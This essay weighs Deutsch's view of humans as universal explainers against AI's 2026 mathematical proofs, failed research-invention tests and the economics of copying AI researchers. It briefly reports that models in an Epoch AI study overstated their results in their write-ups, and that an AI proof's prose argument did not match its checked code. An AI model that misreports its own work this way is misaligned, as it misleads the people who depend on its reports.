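Deutsch's attractive account of human thought shows that explaining reaches much further than evolution does, but not that it reaches everything. Evolution can produce a wing only through a long series of animals that all manage to survive, he told Naval, whereas an aeronautical engineer can think of paper wings on the way to work and reject them without building anything. Deutsch is more cautious than many of his followers about whether explaining reaches everything. In a passage from his book that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, he says there could conceivably be other levels of universality below that of a universal explainer. He knows of no plausible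 argument for separate levels and "tentatively" assumes that there aren't any.

### Could some ideas be closed to us?

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help. If we lack something computers can't supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

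A thing can have a natural explanation that one kind of mind can't grasp. The philosopher McGinn calls this cognitive closure in his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. McGinn writes that representational power "is not all or nothing", so a mind can grasp some properties and be closed to others. A monkey's mind, for instance, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are no less real or natural for that.

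McGinn thinks humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward tells us what pain is like but not how it depends on neurons, and nothing we observe in the brain would make us think of pain. He also argues from the case of bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. If we had the true theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences, we would presumably understand what those experiences are like. But he thinks nobody can form a concept of such experiences without having them, so a full theory of consciousness must also be beyond human understanding.

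Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever picture this, but physicists can describe the particle's behaviour accurately and fit the theory with the rest of what they know. McGinn's bewilderment may likewise show only that the true theory of consciousness would feel strange. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn hasn't shown anything to be beyond human understanding, and they leave open whether something is.

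Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) go further in *The end of science?*, arguing that people can keep combining the tools that extend their minds in new ways, so anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious should have to show that no combination would help. Deutsch similarly tells Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. It is fair to demand this of McGinn, but also of Deutsch, because his claim that no mind could ever understand something humans can't is itself a claim of impossibility. His argument for it also assumes that explaining is all-or-nothing.

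An intermediate position may be more plausible than either. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) discusses the possibility that alien scientists would describe the world in ways we could never follow, even though no part of the world was beyond our understanding. In that case, Deutsch would be wrong about explanations, because we couldn't understand some of the aliens'. But we could still find our own explanations for the same things, which would be just as good for most practical purposes.

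### Differences between people

If every healthy person is a universal explainer, it is odd that people differ so much in what they manage to learn. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing a survey in which over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. Patel asked whether people who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could have invented quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain damage. When anyone else fails to understand something, he said, they lack certain ideas or don't want to go to the trouble of acquiring them. His colleague Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while Deutsch's own relatives, who had to emigrate, soon learned languages they had never meant to speak. The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's summary of it suggests. According to its 1993 report, many people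 at the lowest level could do simple tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may have been just learning English.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about what one would expect if the same person took the test twice. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some feature of a child's appearance that twins share, and that this treatment might affect IQ. This is a bad explanation by his own standard, because he doesn't say which feature or what treatment, and almost any others would explain the correlation as well. His point that a correlation doesn't explain how genes would affect intelligence is stronger.

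He could also concede the point about twins without giving up universality. Genes might affect how quickly people think or how much they can keep in mind, and he already allows that minds differ in speed and memory. But he would then have to admit that such differences matter a great deal, since they would help determine who invents quantum computing.

Working memory is probably the most important example. Psychologists estimate that adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Deutsch generally answers that people can overcome such limits with pencil and paper, and he quotes a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." People also learn to treat a complicated idea as a single item, as a chess player does with a familiar position. But writing ideas down doesn't let anyone think about them all at once. The proof that classifies the finite simple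 groups, the building blocks of symmetry in mathematics, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and very few people have ever understood all of it. Humanity can explain the result only in the sense that somebody understands each part. A mind that could hold the whole proof at once might notice connections that no one person can see.

Perhaps generality comes in degrees, in animals as well as people. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. Deutsch thinks this takes no creativity. He argues that a cat's genes contain very sophisticated programs for moving through unfamiliar places, and that the program for jumping on branches happens to work on door handles. Telling a scary story round a campfire, he says, needs a much less sophisticated program, but no cat can do it. He may be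 right about cats, but he could explain almost any clever animal behaviour this way, so it would be hard to find behaviour that counted against his view.

### Fast, numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a mind could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them:

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
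- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at problems that divide into parts.
- A **quality superintelligence** does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster at the things they can do.

Deutsch's argument for universality doesn't suggest that an artificial mind would have to think at our pace, and it doesn't limit how many minds could work together. Bostrom notes that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, although a mind made of them wouldn't necessarily think faster by the same factor.

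Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, Deutsch's argument applies only to quality superintelligence, and it doesn't rule out all of that. Bostrom defines it by what humans can't do in practice, whereas Deutsch's conclusion is about what they could do in principle, with unlimited time. Bostrom even thinks that all three forms could eventually achieve the same things, because each could build the others. A mind that could hold the whole classification of the finite simple groups in its head would have a quality advantage over every living mathematician, even if it had no ideas that they couldn't understand. Deutsch's argument rules out only a mind with ideas that humans could never understand, however long they had and whatever tools they used.

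If humans are universal but slow, a believer in transformative AI can answer the puzzle of the eight billion minds by promising ideas that people would otherwise not reach until the year 3000, though not ideas that are forever beyond us. Suppose an explanation takes 300 years of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Nobody lives that long, and colleagues can help only with the parts that don't depend on each other. A mind that thought a thousand times as fast would finish in under four months, if it didn't have to wait for experiments. The puzzle still applies to problems that many people can share, and to those where something other than thinking takes up most of the time.

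Universality would also make a fast mind's discoveries more useful to everyone else. Following an explanation is usually much quicker than finding it. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and physics students now learn the basics in a single course. If Deutsch is right, people could also learn whatever a machine explained to them, provided the explanation was short enough to get through in a lifetime.

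## Can AI create new explanations, or only find answers?

People could learn much more from a machine that gave them explanations than from one that gave them only answers, because they could apply an explanation to other problems. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The most famous of the new proofs is 17 million lines of computer code, and the mathematician who released it had not yet mastered its mathematics. People disagree about whether a system that produces such a proof is explaining anything.

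### Altman's test

Deutsch holds that language models do not create explanations, however well they restate other people's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to him in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity (the unsolved problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and can tell us why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that passing would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

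Deutsch cares about why and how someone arrived at an idea because he thinks we recognise general intelligence in people by these stories. Einstein, for example, began to work out general relativity after realising in 1907 that a man falling off a roof wouldn't feel his own weight. Deutsch says human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", whereas turning a prompt into an output is mechanical.

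Failing the test would mean very little, because no human has solved quantum gravity either, and Deutsch still thinks every healthy person is a universal explainer. Passing it would be impressive, although the storytelling part seems too easy. A model that has learned from thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a moving account of being inspired even if nothing like that had happened.

Someone can explain a thing without having chosen the problem. In 1600 the astronomer Tycho Brahe told his new assistant, Johannes Kepler, to work on the orbit of Mars, and Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Choosing its own problems may matter a great deal to whether an AI is a person, but much less to how useful it is to astronomers.

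### Sutton: try things, test them, keep what works

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His standard for discovery is easier to apply than Deutsch's. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks that to discover something, a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep the ones that work.

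A model that only imitates its training data can generate variations on ideas but cannot evaluate them, so any good new idea it happens to produce is lost.

Sutton accepts that some AI systems make discoveries, because they can test their ideas. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, could estimate whether a strange move improved its chances of winning. AlphaProof can check a step in a proof, and Claude Code can run a program to see whether it works. His criticism therefore applies to a chatbot that gives the first answer it comes up with, but not to most of the agents companies were using at the end of 2026.

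This is close to Popper's guessing and criticising, except that someone else usually supplies the test. Go has rules for who won, whereas scientists often have to argue about what would count as a good answer before they can look for one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, expects such methods to spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that these methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

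### AI as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with print, libraries and markets, all of which let people use what others know. A market price, for example, reflects the knowledge of millions of buyers and sellers without understanding anything itself. The paper argues that it is a mistake to ask whether a large model is a mind.

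*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) includes the folk tale of stone soup, in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone, then persuades the villagers to improve it with their own vegetables and meat. A language model's ingredients also come from other people, who wrote the text it learned from, rated its answers and thought of the questions.

The mathematical results of 2026 do use a lot of other people's work. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly the same distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model used some very difficult mathematics by humans, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

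The comparison with print is right that AI draws on existing material, but it doesn't account for the new results. Human mathematicians also build on other people's theorems, whereas a printing press only reproduces what is in the manuscript. Even if the comparison held, it wouldn't make AI unimportant, since print changed a great deal.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion can't be more than about 1.1 million, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

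Riemann found that the error behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves. Each wave comes from a point called a zero and grows in proportion to x^β, where β depends on the zero. The hypothesis is that β is exactly 1/2 for every wave. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million, while x^0.6 is about 16 million, so even one zero with a larger β would eventually make the primes much less regular.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

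1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than x^0.5, throughout stretches of numbers as far out as one likes.
2. A wave with β above 1/2 would break through that ceiling, so there are no such waves.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2. If none is above, none is below.

Mathematicians already understood the second and third parts well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses a chain of about √x "theta lifts", each converting one highly symmetrical function into another. If x is a trillion, the chain would have about a million lifts.

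Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. He also supplied an analogy with an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Claude suggested the length of the chain and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Quanta Magazine, the result needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

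The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. But the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). An expert who read Alpöge's outline told Quanta Magazine that it seemed like the work of an insane person, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

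Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take about 23 years. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, which would take about five months to read at the same pace. Other mathematicians had AI write accounts of the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, including a 73-page one that lists the steps it does not prove. McBurnett also reports that the company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis within ten days, although its result still depends on three published theorems.

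That last result is some evidence that the proof contains an explanation, even if few people have grasped it yet, because a mere answer wouldn't help with the next problem. The case isn't a clean test of Deutsch's view, since Alpöge supplied the starting analogy. But the later steps were outside his expertise, so it would be odd to credit him with every idea in the argument.

### Did the proof need new mathematics?

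Many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to need a deep new insight. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October, five weeks before the announcement, Tao still suggested that humans and AI might make progress on it around 2050.

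As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the Riemann proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it may well have needed new connections between fields. Zador, a neuroscientist, sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over about 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. The sorting was automatic and based on file names, so the numbers are rough.

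Zador compares this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of moves. The comparison seems unfair to Claude and Alpöge. They used an analogy to decide where to look, and a blind search through possible arguments would have been unlikely to produce a chain of theta lifts.

Even eight billion people can't easily supply breadth of knowledge. A human number theorist may spend ten years mastering two or three fields. If a proof is hard to find because no one person knows all the relevant fields, adding more specialists won't necessarily help, since they would also have to know what to ask one another.

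### Navier–Stokes and an answer without a solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether the equations allow a smooth flow to become infinitely fast. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that they do if an outside force pushes the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, proved that they do even without the force.

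Their strategy is easy to picture. Suppose a swirl of fluid takes one second to turn into a copy of itself that is half as wide and twice as fast. The equations imply that the next halving takes a quarter of a second, and the one after that a sixteenth. So infinitely many halvings take only

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

and by then the speed is infinite. (The real ratio needn't be a half.) A computer first builds a flow that nearly repeats itself like this, and a proof then establishes that an exact one exists close by. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says this was one of the routes people had expected to work. He ranks the result as better "digested" than the Riemann proof, though it still needs a properly written paper.

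In *After Math*, a philosophical essay about OpenAI's September result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that solving a problem takes both a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. In the past the two nearly always came together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. They think OpenAI produced an answer but not a solution.

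OpenAI did publish a written argument with its Lean code. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper Torres describes, that the two don't match, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one people were reading. This is a problem for Altman's test, because if a model's written proof can differ from its checked one, its account of how it made a discovery could easily differ from what it did.

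Tao (2026) raised a more practical worry a few days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a proof wouldn't change weather forecasting. The problem was valuable mainly for what mathematicians would discover while working on it, and an AI answer could spoil that.

The rush to simplify the Riemann proof suggests that mathematicians don't always lose interest once they have an answer, but it was the most famous problem in mathematics. Few people are likely to spend a month on a typical one of OpenAI's 377 results. In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao expects correct proofs to pile up faster than anyone can write readable versions, which he calls "proof indigestion".

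### Proofs that experts could follow

Other AI results have been easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have made sense of OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a weaker limit on the zeros than the Riemann hypothesis does. One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering".

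Computer scientists also learned from the refutation of two assumptions they had long relied on. The best methods for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, took time roughly proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. The best methods for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network took roughly n³. The assumptions were that neither time could be substantially improved. An internal Anthropic model found better methods for both problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

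For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2 per cent of the time, which computer users won't notice. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems couldn't have faster methods either, and those arguments no longer work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could hardly have strengthened the proof without understanding it, so in this case an AI seems to have taught experts why something was true.

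Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every reasonably well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace, a question known as the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space around, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator doesn't move anything out of, like the axis of a spinning globe. According to the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found an operator without one, and Anthropic posted the paper on 2 December with Claude as its author. The paper is only five pages long, and it is too recent for anyone to know what else it might lead to.

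Explanations can come before proofs, as with quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists have used it for about fifty years to explain the strong nuclear force, without a proof that the theory made mathematical sense in four dimensions. In October, OpenAI released a proof for the pure version of the theory, which leaves out matter. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accept the proof but complain that OpenAI didn't properly credit the human work behind it. The proof completes half of another of the Clay Institute's prize problems and makes physicists more certain of an explanation they already had.

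### Are AI proofs harder to understand?

Zador suggests that a theory feels like understanding when it is small enough to work through in your head. Newton's law of gravity, for example, covers both the moon and a falling apple in a single line. Mathematicians can compress a proof in a similar way by proving a useful intermediate result once and then referring back to it.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of the available compression Lean proofs achieve. AI proofs achieved 31 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human mathematics. Among proofs that didn't call on automatic tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

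Many people have revised Mathlib, so this comparison partly measures the difference between a first draft and revised work. Sernau's much shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can do some of the revision too. Tao calls AI's record on exposition so far "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to explain trivial steps at length and skim over the interesting ones.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found another difference by having AI systems prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For the same proposition, the AI systems' choices of which earlier results to use were nearly twice as similar to each other as to Euclid's. A modern person might also prove the propositions differently from Euclid, so this isn't necessarily a difference between AI and humans in general. But the similarity among the AI proofs is some evidence that AI systems tend to think alike.

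### What AI has failed to invent

Inventing a new way to train AI models seems to suit Sutton's kind of discovery, since researchers can try it and measure the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

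This is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction, but perhaps not a lasting one. Lean can check a step in a proof almost instantly, whereas each test of a training method takes time and money, so a model gets far fewer attempts. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, which was already in their training data. Tests of invention go out of date quickly because once an invention is public, the next model's training data probably includes it.

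In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the agents failed at the part of research that no program can check, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

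A simpler experiment tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the underlying explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict new paths very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the model's answers was strange and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits instead of learning about gravity.

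The model was small and trained only on orbits, so the result may not apply to a system that has been trained on physics books and can run experiments. Humans have also predicted orbits without knowing the law that explains them. Kepler published his ellipses in 1609, and they predicted the planets' positions very well, but nobody had the law of gravity until Newton published it in 1687.

### Proofs, predictions, explanations and problems

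A proof shows that something is true, a prediction describes what will happen or what we would find if we looked, and an explanation gives the reason. Deciding what to work on is a separate task.

| Case | What AI produced | Where the problem came from | Do people know why it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proof, with expert guidance | Riemann, 1859; Alpöge chose it | Barely, though accounts are improving |
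| Navier–Stokes | Proof | Clay Institute's prize list | The strategy, but not every detail |
| Quantum Yang–Mills | Proof | Clay Institute's prize list | Physicists had the theory already |
| Invariant subspaces | Counterexample | A question decades old | Too early to tell |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Faster methods, with proof | Standard assumptions in the field | Yes, at least two experts do |
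| Epoch AI's training test | A method with a small gain | Epoch AI | Not the main aim |
| Kirgis and colleagues' study | Engineering, but no accepted finding | Human researchers | No accepted result to explain |
| Vafa and colleagues' orbits | Prediction | Human researchers | Yes, but not from the model |

In every row, people supplied the problem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses Turing's 1936 paper to explain why this could matter. Before Turing could prove anything about computation, he had to notice that mathematics could describe a clerk mechanically following rules. Nobody could have set him this as an exercise, because writing the exercise would have required having the idea first.

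For now, people have plenty of problems to give AI. Doctors can list hundreds of diseases they don't understand, and an AI that could explain them could still do a great deal even if it never chose its own problems. But it might miss new fields that begin with a question nobody had thought to ask.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as universities already do for a new proof. If proofs become easy to produce, the people who can explain them may become more valuable.

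AI can also help with criticism, which Deutsch and Popper consider half of how knowledge grows. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician published a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Referees would probably have taken months or years to do the same.

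### Could predictions transform a field anyway?

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best example of prediction without much explanation. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Over half a century, biologists had worked out the shapes of around 200,000 proteins by experiment. By 2022, AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million.

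AlphaFold learned from known protein shapes and from comparisons between species. If two distant parts of a protein chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit a change in the other. AlphaFold combines many such clues to predict a shape and estimates how accurate each part is likely to be, but it doesn't describe how the chain folds into that shape.

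Sutton counts AlphaFold among the systems that make discoveries, although it fits his three steps less well than AlphaGo does. AlphaFold learned mostly from examples, and the final test of its predictions is a laboratory experiment.

Biologists have used AlphaFold's predictions to find explanations. In 2024 a team led by Andrea Pauli in Vienna was studying how sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a protein called TMEM81 joins two others already known to be involved. The team's experiments on fish and mice supported the idea that sperm need all three. The team used AlphaFold to decide what to test and did the rest of the work themselves, much as earlier biologists did with the microscope.

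Predictions can transform a field if people are there to use them. But the predictions are less reliable where conditions differ from those the system learned from, much as Appert's canning method was less reliable in bigger tins. For example, AlphaFold may predict almost the same shape for a healthy protein and one with a mutation that ruins it.

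## What would AI add if it were no more able than people?

Suppose a company builds an AI that is as able as a competent human researcher. It has no ideas a person couldn't have, and it makes about as many mistakes. It would still differ from a person, because its owner could copy it, run it all night and speed it up with faster hardware.

### Advantages that don't need extra ability

People have to educate each new researcher from the beginning, whereas a company trains a model once, at great expense, and every copy starts with everything the model has learned. Every copy also starts with the same gaps and faults, so copies tend to make the same mistakes, while doctors from different medical schools make different ones.

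Copying an AI costs almost nothing, but each copy needs a computer to run on. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that found the company's September proof had about 10,000 working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An outside estimate is that a customer would have paid up to about $10 million, and that the computing cost OpenAI nearer $1 million. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each cost roughly $1 to $11 an hour.

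Machines can also work around the clock. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, tried this with ordinary coding agents. They gave the agents a topic and access to the literature, supplied no ideas, and told them not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, longer than the agents took to produce the work.

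Speed is harder to compare. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), or about 30 words a second for each agent, twelve times as fast as most people talk. But writing quickly isn't the same as thinking quickly, and the agents probably wrote many of those words while pursuing dead ends. Running a model faster usually means giving each copy more of the hardware, so an owner has to choose between faster copies and more of them.

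The last advantage is shared learning. When a person learns something, everyone else has to learn it again from an explanation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a machine's experiences can be stored and replayed to train other machines. Copies of the same model could also share the small adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers, so each would benefit from what the others learned. This has limits, because a record of another machine's decisions may not show what would have happened if it had decided differently. Many of today's agents share what they learn much as people do, by writing to each other. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

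### Deutsch's case for expecting little

When interviewers at Sana put most of these advantages to Deutsch, he compared language models with printing and thought they already helped him write perhaps twice as fast. But he thought such tools mainly spread information, whereas AGIs would create new knowledge. He thought that would be good, but no different in kind from having more people.

Several of Deutsch's objections apply only if software has to be a person to do a researcher's job. If it doesn't, companies can get the benefits of millions of researchers from software that Deutsch would class with the printing press.

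Deutsch doubts that there would be large numbers of AGIs, mainly because he thinks they would seldom copy themselves. In his view, an AGI would be a person, so treating it as property would be slavery, and it would own the computer it ran on. To copy itself, it would need a second computer, which it would then have to give up to the copy, because the copy would be a person too. He thinks an AGI that needed more computing power would usually prefer to extend its existing computer. It would have to pay for this, perhaps by taking a job, with the same rights as any other employee.

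This objection depends on AGIs being persons and on the law treating them as persons. Some experts would agree that AGIs would be persons. Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, argued that general intelligence requires emotions, which require subjective experience. Deutsch would be very surprised if creativity and consciousness were unrelated. But companies copy their models freely today, and a company that makes money from a million copies has a reason to deny that any of them is a person.

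Even if AGIs had full rights, a few that liked copying themselves might be enough to create a large population, since their copies would presumably like it too. If one AGI and all its copies each made a copy once a month, there would be 4,096 of them after a year and nearly 17 million after two. They would need to earn enough to pay for their computers, so Deutsch is right that resources would limit them, but resources limit every population. Rights would probably matter more for working hours, since an AGI with rights could refuse to work 168 hours a week.

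Deutsch also doubts that identical copies would be worth much. When Sana's founder asked him whether a billion intelligences of his level would be a massive advantage, Deutsch replied that "having two might be an advantage". He appealed to the law of comparative advantage, which says that people gain from trade by specialising in what they are relatively good at. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. Two clones would gain nothing by swapping tasks, because they have no such differences, and they would compete for the same job.

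But comparative advantage explains why people trade, not how much their work is worth. Two identical surgeons can treat twice as many patients as one. Each may earn less, which benefits patients at the surgeons' expense. Deutsch's point is much stronger for research, where repeating a discovery adds little. Copies can work on different problems, though. Adam Smith thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ mostly because of their habits and education, and identical minds could also become different by doing different work.

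This disagreement about clones would arise whether or not the copies were persons. Deutsch adds that a billion copies would all want the same perfect job, but that matters only if the copies have wishes. If they have none, their owner can assign them different jobs.

Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, asked Deutsch whether two of him thinking in parallel would have achieved more than one. Deutsch said that two lifetimes in series would be better, because two copies in parallel would both do the same thing. He seems to concede that speed alone could add a good deal, because a machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person would get through 400 years of thought in series during a 40-year career.

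He again answers that people can have faster hardware too, but that answer works only if someone finds a way to speed up the brain. Whether the machine is a person makes no difference here.

His point about waiting for experiments applies to both people and tools. If his astronomer needed three years of thought before the three years of satellite data, thinking ten times as fast would cut the project from six years to 3.3. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a model for quantifying such "marginal returns to intelligence" and proposes linking tests of AI to the opportunities in each field.

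### A million copies

Take a million copies of our competent researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person and working 168 hours a week instead of 40. In hours of human work, they amount to:

1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42 million full-time workers

UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), research spending grew by an average of 4.9 per cent a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, so there are probably 10 million or more researchers now.

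Adding 42 million workers to 9 million multiplies research effort by about 5.7. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ, the measure of this effect in the idea production function, at 0.75:

5.7^0.75 ≈ 3.7

So progress would at first be about 3.7 times as fast as now, or 3.4 times if there are already ten million researchers. It would then slow as discoveries got harder. At $1 to $11 an hour, a million copies would cost roughly $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which is at most about a twentieth of what the world spends on research. That much demand for chips might well push up their price.

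The calculation treats one fast mind as if it were 42 ordinary ones working side by side, which is wrong in a way that matters. A fast mind doesn't duplicate its own work, because it remembers what it did yesterday. Suppose the million copies did all the research themselves, and that it was pure thought. There would be only a ninth as many researchers as in 2018, so they would get in each other's way less, and each would work 42 times as fast:

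(1/9)^0.75 × 42 ≈ 8

That is about eight times the human pace, and more than twice the earlier answer, even if the human researchers do nothing. In fields where everyone has to wait for experiments, even 3.7 is probably too high.

### Trammell: how much research can happen at once?

A bigger problem is that the calculation has no upper limit. With a billion copies instead of a million, the same formula gives about 565 times the present pace, or a year of progress in less than sixteen hours. The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such extrapolation is implausible.

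Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. Even a huge team of engineers won't manage this in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this, each depending on the one before. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls anything that helps people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

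He thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth, because the world has seldom had enough researchers to reach it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the related point that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to share.

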